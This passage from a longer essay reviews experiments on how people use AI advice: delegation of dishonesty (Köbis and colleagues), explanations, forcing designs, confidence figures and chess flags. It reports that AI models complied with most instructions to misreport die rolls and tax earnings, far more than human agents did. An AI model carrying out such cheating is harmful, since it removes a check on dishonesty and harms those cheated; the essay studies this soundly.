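The developer left a gap in her instruction by accident. People can also leave one to avoid openly asking for something they would be ashamed of. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a standard measure of cheating. People privately saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. An honest person would earn 35 cents on average, and someone who reported a six every time would earn 60.

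In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do it, in one of three ways.

| Method | What the person did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Stated which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports, from honest to always six | About 50% |
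| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results for them were almost the same.

A person who cheats by writing rules has to state that a roll of two should be reported as a six, whereas someone who turns the dial towards profit can leave the lie unstated and tell herself that the machine chose how to make the money. Köbis and colleagues think this makes cheating morally easier. Their measures of people's moral emotions gave no clear picture, so the explanation is based on what people did. It also doesn't explain why honesty fell from 95 to 75 per cent when people wrote rules, which the researchers hadn't expected. Perhaps planning a lie in general is easier than lying about a roll you have just seen.

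The 15 per cent figure may exaggerate the effect of the dial. The dial had seven settings, so if only the accuracy end counted as honest, about 14 per cent of people choosing at random would count as honest. Some people may have picked a middle setting as a compromise without knowing what it would do. However, the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported, so the way they counted honest people can't explain the whole difference.

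People who chose a dishonest set of examples to train a machine probably knew what they would get, since people in a separate check mostly predicted correctly how a machine would behave after training on each set. They were more in charge than they might admit, and could blame the machine for a result they had wanted and, in effect, asked for. In the trolley experiment, by contrast, people mistook a verdict that advice had influenced for their own.

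People instruct coding agents in words rather than with a dial. Words can be as vague as a dial setting, but most participants didn't use them that way. When they wrote instructions, about a quarter asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as when they set rules. In the die-roll task, there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked human agents to. In a second task, where people reported earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross, they intended machines to declare 82.9 per cent of the income and humans 85.0 per cent.

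The larger difference was in how often the agents obeyed. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The four AI models complied with about 95 per cent of them in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in the tax task. All four date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the person's instructions reduced the four models' compliance the most. A general reminder about honesty worked less well.

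An employer who wants to cheat usually has to find an employee willing to help, so employees' consciences limit what the employer can do. A machine that complies removes that limit and gives the employer more control over the result, at the expense of the people harmed by the cheating. These models caused harm by doing as people told them, whereas Wiener feared that clever machines would come to dominate their owners, as he supposed educated Greek slaves had often dominated their Roman masters.

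## Which changes help people judge advice

If people follow bad advice because of how a machine presents it, presenting it better should protect them. But those who think it reasonable to follow a good adviser would object that this could also make people reject correct advice. To judge a change in presentation, we therefore need to measure both how much wrong advice people reject and how much correct advice they still follow.

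A useful change has to help people tell good advice from bad, and making them more suspicious isn't enough. If a machine is right 90 per cent of the time and a warning makes people reject an extra tenth of its answers, right and wrong alike, they reject nine more right answers for every extra wrong one.

### Explanations

People who see an AI's reasons might notice when one is bad. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this on tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation could highlight the words that had most influenced the AI. For the law school questions, one of the researchers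 wrote a short argument for the AI's answer.

Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone, 89 per cent with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88 per cent when its reasons were added. For beer reviews and law school questions, explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The researchers wrote their arguments in the same tone for right and wrong answers, so a confident argument didn't mean the AI was right. A chatbot that can argue fluently for any answer may cause the same problem.

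The exception was the book reviews, where people who saw the highlights did slightly better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews themselves, and so learned to rely on it less.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by it. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier. They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. An AI that was right 80 per cent of the time suggested an exit, and some people also saw its route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

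On small and medium-sized mazes, the drawn route made no detectable difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw the route. Solving a maze that size takes a long search, but checking whether a line crosses a wall is fairly quick. Accuracy also rose on the large mazes, so any loss from rejecting right answers was smaller than the gain from rejecting wrong ones.

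The same route written as a list of directions ("left, left, up") didn't help. People would have had to trace it through the maze, which is almost as much work as finding the exit themselves. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each right answer also reduced over-reliance, which fits the idea that people decide whether checking is worth the effort.

In one version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. This shows that people will reject advice when they can see it is wrong. The color change is less useful as a design, because software that could detect the crossing could simply discard the answer.

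Explanations can also make an AI seem more competent than it is. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether used cars were worth more than $15,000. Participants got advice from an AI that the researchers had set to be right half the time, and about half of them also saw how much each feature of a car had affected that advice. Over 12 cars, people changed an average of 1.0 right answers to wrong ones and 0.6 wrong answers to right ones, so the advice made their answers less accurate on average.

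People who found the AI more transparent made more changes from wrong to right and more from right to wrong. They trusted its competence more and assigned it more responsibility for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more changes from right to wrong. With those attitudes held constant, people who found the AI more transparent made fewer changes from right to wrong. Matschak and colleagues still conclude that transparency can encourage over-reliance.

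The evidence that explanations cause this harm is weak. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not people's impressions of transparency, which they measured after the task. People who had already followed the AI might have rated it as clear and competent to justify doing so. The explanations themselves had a correlation of only 0.105 with changes from right to wrong, which could easily be chance in a group of 200. The study does suggest that these explanations didn't help people much, as knowing that a car's age lowered the AI's estimate doesn't tell anyone what the car would sell for.

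### Deciding first, waiting or asking

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions. In one, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and the third hid it until they clicked a button.

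The 199 people in the analysis looked at photographs of meals. They picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly three times out of four. The table combines the three forcing designs, which didn't differ significantly from one another, and compares them with designs that showed the advice and an explanation at once. The second row is estimated from the other two.

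| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice at once | Had to decide first, wait or ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs reduced the share of people who followed it from 64 to 48 per cent. More people found the right ingredient as a result, though still far fewer than among those who had no AI. About half of the people who rejected the AI's wrong choice then picked another wrong ingredient from the ten options.

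Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people seem to have made less use of the AI's correct advice. Per 100 meals, the forcing designs gained about five right answers where the AI was wrong and lost about four where it was right. If the AI were right 90 per cent of the time, the same behaviour would gain two right answers and lose four or five. By this rough estimate, forcing people to think would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 79 per cent of the time. It might still be worthwhile with a better AI if following a wrong answer did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

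A delay or an extra click is the same for right and wrong advice, so it doesn't indicate which advice is right. It gives people an opportunity to work out the answer themselves, but some are more inclined to do so than others. Among people who said they enjoyed demanding mental work, the forcing designs cut the rate of following wrong advice from 77 to 57 per cent. Among the rest, the rate fell from 50 to 37 per cent, which could be due to chance. Hedman's experiment with pictures of eardrums showed that people sometimes abandon even a considered first answer after receiving wrong advice.

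### Stated confidence

A machine can also show how likely its answer is to be right. This could help people who can't check the answer see when their own judgment may be more reliable.

Bansal and colleagues used 50 beer reviews and divided them at the AI's median confidence. The AI was right about 24 of the 25 reviews on which it was more confident and 18 of the other 25. Suppose a person accepts the AI's more confident answers and judges the other reviews herself, with the 82 per cent accuracy that people averaged alone. She would get 24 + 20.5 = 44.5 right out of 50, or 89 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the AI alone. Participants who saw the AI's confidence also happened to score 89 per cent, although nobody knows whether people working alone would have reached 82 per cent on the harder half.

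Some participants described doing something like this, including one who accepted the AI's advice whenever its confidence was above 85 per cent. But everyone with AI help saw the confidence figures, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the figures contributed. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, one of the designs that showed advice immediately also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure, and this made no significant difference.

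Signs that an AI is uncertain can also lead people to reject too much of its advice. Bansal and colleagues tried a design that gave reasons for the AI's second choice as well as its first whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed less with the low-confidence answers, but they weren't significantly more accurate. Most of those answers were correct, so disagreeing more could help only if people picked out the wrong ones. The design also didn't protect people from the AI's error on the one review it got wrong with high confidence.

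Confidence figures help only if they match the machine's real accuracy. The AI's original figures didn't, so Bansal and colleagues had to correct them using reviews whose answers they knew. Neither experiment involved a chatbot, and correcting a chatbot's figures would be harder because people ask it about almost anything. It may say it is "fairly sure" about both a tax rule and the colour of a uniform in a film when one answer has a 95 per cent chance of being right and the other has a 20 per cent chance. Still, accurate confidence figures might help people like those who accepted made-up film details in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, since they couldn't check the answers and saw no sign of doubt in them.

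### Flagging a decision without recommending one

An AI can also flag a decision as important and leave the person to make it. In an article for the business school INSEAD, republished by Knowledge at Wharton, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe an experiment that compared this with giving the answer. About 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 titled masters, played full games. In some games, the AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only flagged such moments, and in the rest it gave no help.

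Players who received the best move did well on that move but took longer and made more mistakes on later ones. A flag improved the immediate move less, but players also did better on later moves. Both kinds of help were better than none. For expert players, flags provided more than 70 per cent of the benefit of recommended moves, while weaker players benefited less from them.

The advice was extremely accurate, so the experiment can't show whether flags help people reject bad advice. It does show that even correct advice can have drawbacks. Poulidis and colleagues think that players who received a move put in less effort and were less prepared for what came next. A player who finds a strong move herself has usually worked out how she will answer her opponent's different replies. If the AI gives her the move, she may have no plan.

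The recommended move could also be wrong for the player who has to carry on from it. Chess engines choose the best move on the assumption that perfect play will follow. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that a helper who can intervene only once should choose the move with the best expected result given how the person will play. If a player would win half the time after the engine's move but 60 per cent of the time after a simpler one, the simpler move is better advice for her, even if the engine's move wins with perfect play. If this problem caused the later mistakes in the experiment, advice suited to the player could reduce them without any change in her effort.

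The same thing can happen outside chess. A chatbot might recommend the investment plan with the highest expected return, and its user might sell everything in the first bad month because she never understood why the plan would fluctuate. A cautious plan that she would stick to could leave her better off. A person can therefore sometimes do better by rejecting advice that is correct on paper, and classifying advice only as right or wrong doesn't capture this.

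Flags have limits too. Nobody can copy a wrong answer from a flag, but people may stop looking when there isn't one. Radiologists missed more cancers when an AI failed to mark them, and a chess player who got used to flags might likewise relax during unflagged moves. A player also learns from a flag that a search is likely to be worth the effort, which she wouldn't normally know. If a system at work flagged every second decision, people would soon be unable to tell from a flag whether a search was worthwhile.

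### Warnings and training

A general warning that a machine makes mistakes can help if it prompts people to check evidence they already have, even though it doesn't identify which answers are wrong. In Skitka's cockpit experiment, explaining the errors in advance helped only with the aid's wrong directives, which students could check against the gauges. It didn't help with events the aid had missed, probably because students had no cue for when to look.

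Vicente and Matute's warnings also worked in a task where anyone could check the advice by comparing two colours, so their results are weaker evidence about tasks where checking needs expertise. The trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan can't show whether training helped them judge advice, because it had no untrained group.

Practice with feedback, another form of training, can teach people how far to trust a machine overall. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer whether it was right. One person judging book reviews stopped taking the AI's advice after two mistakes and read every review carefully. Another, judging beer reviews, got several wrong alone and then decided to follow the AI every time. Always following the AI would have scored 84 per cent, slightly more than people averaged alone. Both people had learned to change how often they followed the AI, but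 they hadn't learned how to recognise a bad answer.

A proper test of training would assign people to it at random and then give everyone a mixture of right and wrong advice. If trained people rejected more of both, the training would have made them warier without making them better judges. Asking people how critical they feel after a course can't show the difference.

### When checking is possible

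Attempts to improve how people use advice have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and counted seven in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which the intervention reduced it and six with no clear effect. Much of the variation may come from whether people could check the answer.

A remedy that helps people check advice can reduce their acceptance of wrong advice without making them reject correct advice more often. For example, someone who traces a suggested route through a maze will find that it crosses a wall only if the route is wrong. When people can't check, a remedy can only change how willing they are to accept advice in general. Explanations often increase that willingness, and warnings may reduce it. Calibrated confidence figures are the main exception, because they give people useful information about an answer they can't check.

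The mazes provide the best support for this account, because the drawn and written routes contained the same information and differed only in how hard they were to check. Comparisons between meals, cars and cockpits are weaker evidence, since those experiments also differed in many other ways. But maze routes are unusually easy to check. The explanation for a wrong diagnosis may contain only true sentences and still mislead because it omits a symptom.

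Explanations seem most useful for tasks that are hard to do but easy to check. If the chatbot showed the woman with the bonus the two interest rates behind its recommendation, she could compare them with her bank statements in a minute, which would help her catch an error about the loan. No explanation could help her check how much she should value the holiday, because only she can decide that.

### What users prefer

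Developers may have little reason to offer designs that make people think. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people rated the forcing designs as more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. On average, though, the forcing designs were only slightly less popular. When people rated how much they wanted to use the system often, on a five-point scale, the forcing designs scored 3.62 and the others 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance. The drop was larger, from 3.75 to 3.44, among people who enjoyed demanding mental work, even though they benefited most from the forcing designs.

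Users can also like a design that doesn't make them more accurate. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of the people who saw phrases that a researcher had chosen to highlight said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its recommendation and confidence. The two groups were about equally accurate. Bansal and colleagues didn't test whether this difference in ratings was due to chance, but they found a similar one on the other two tasks. A developer who relied on these ratings would have picked the version with highlighted phrases. Claude's users likewise gave a higher share of positive ratings to conversations that could disempower them.

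A company that understood this could still lose customers if it were the only one to act on it. Someone choosing between two chatbots will immediately notice that one makes her wait 30 seconds, but may never notice that it saves her from a mistake a month later. Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. That would annoy users less, but the software would need to predict when its advice might be wrong and when the person could do better.

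The conflict is smaller when a remedy saves people effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues let 76 people choose between solving mazes with only an AI's suggestion for a fixed reward and giving up part of that reward to see its explanation too. People gave up more for a route drawn on the maze than for written directions, and more on medium-sized mazes than on easy ones. They were willing to pay for explanations that made checking easier. But they may have been paying to finish sooner, and a persuasive explanation that led them to skip the check would save even more time.

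Organisations that buy AI for their staff can demand evidence more easily than individual users can. Before choosing a diagnostic tool, a hospital could give doctors past cases with known outcomes and a realistic share of wrong advice. It could compare designs by how much wrong advice the doctors rejected and how much right advice they accepted. Preferences would still matter, because doctors can ignore a tool they dislike, as the dispatchers in Copenhagen seem to have done.
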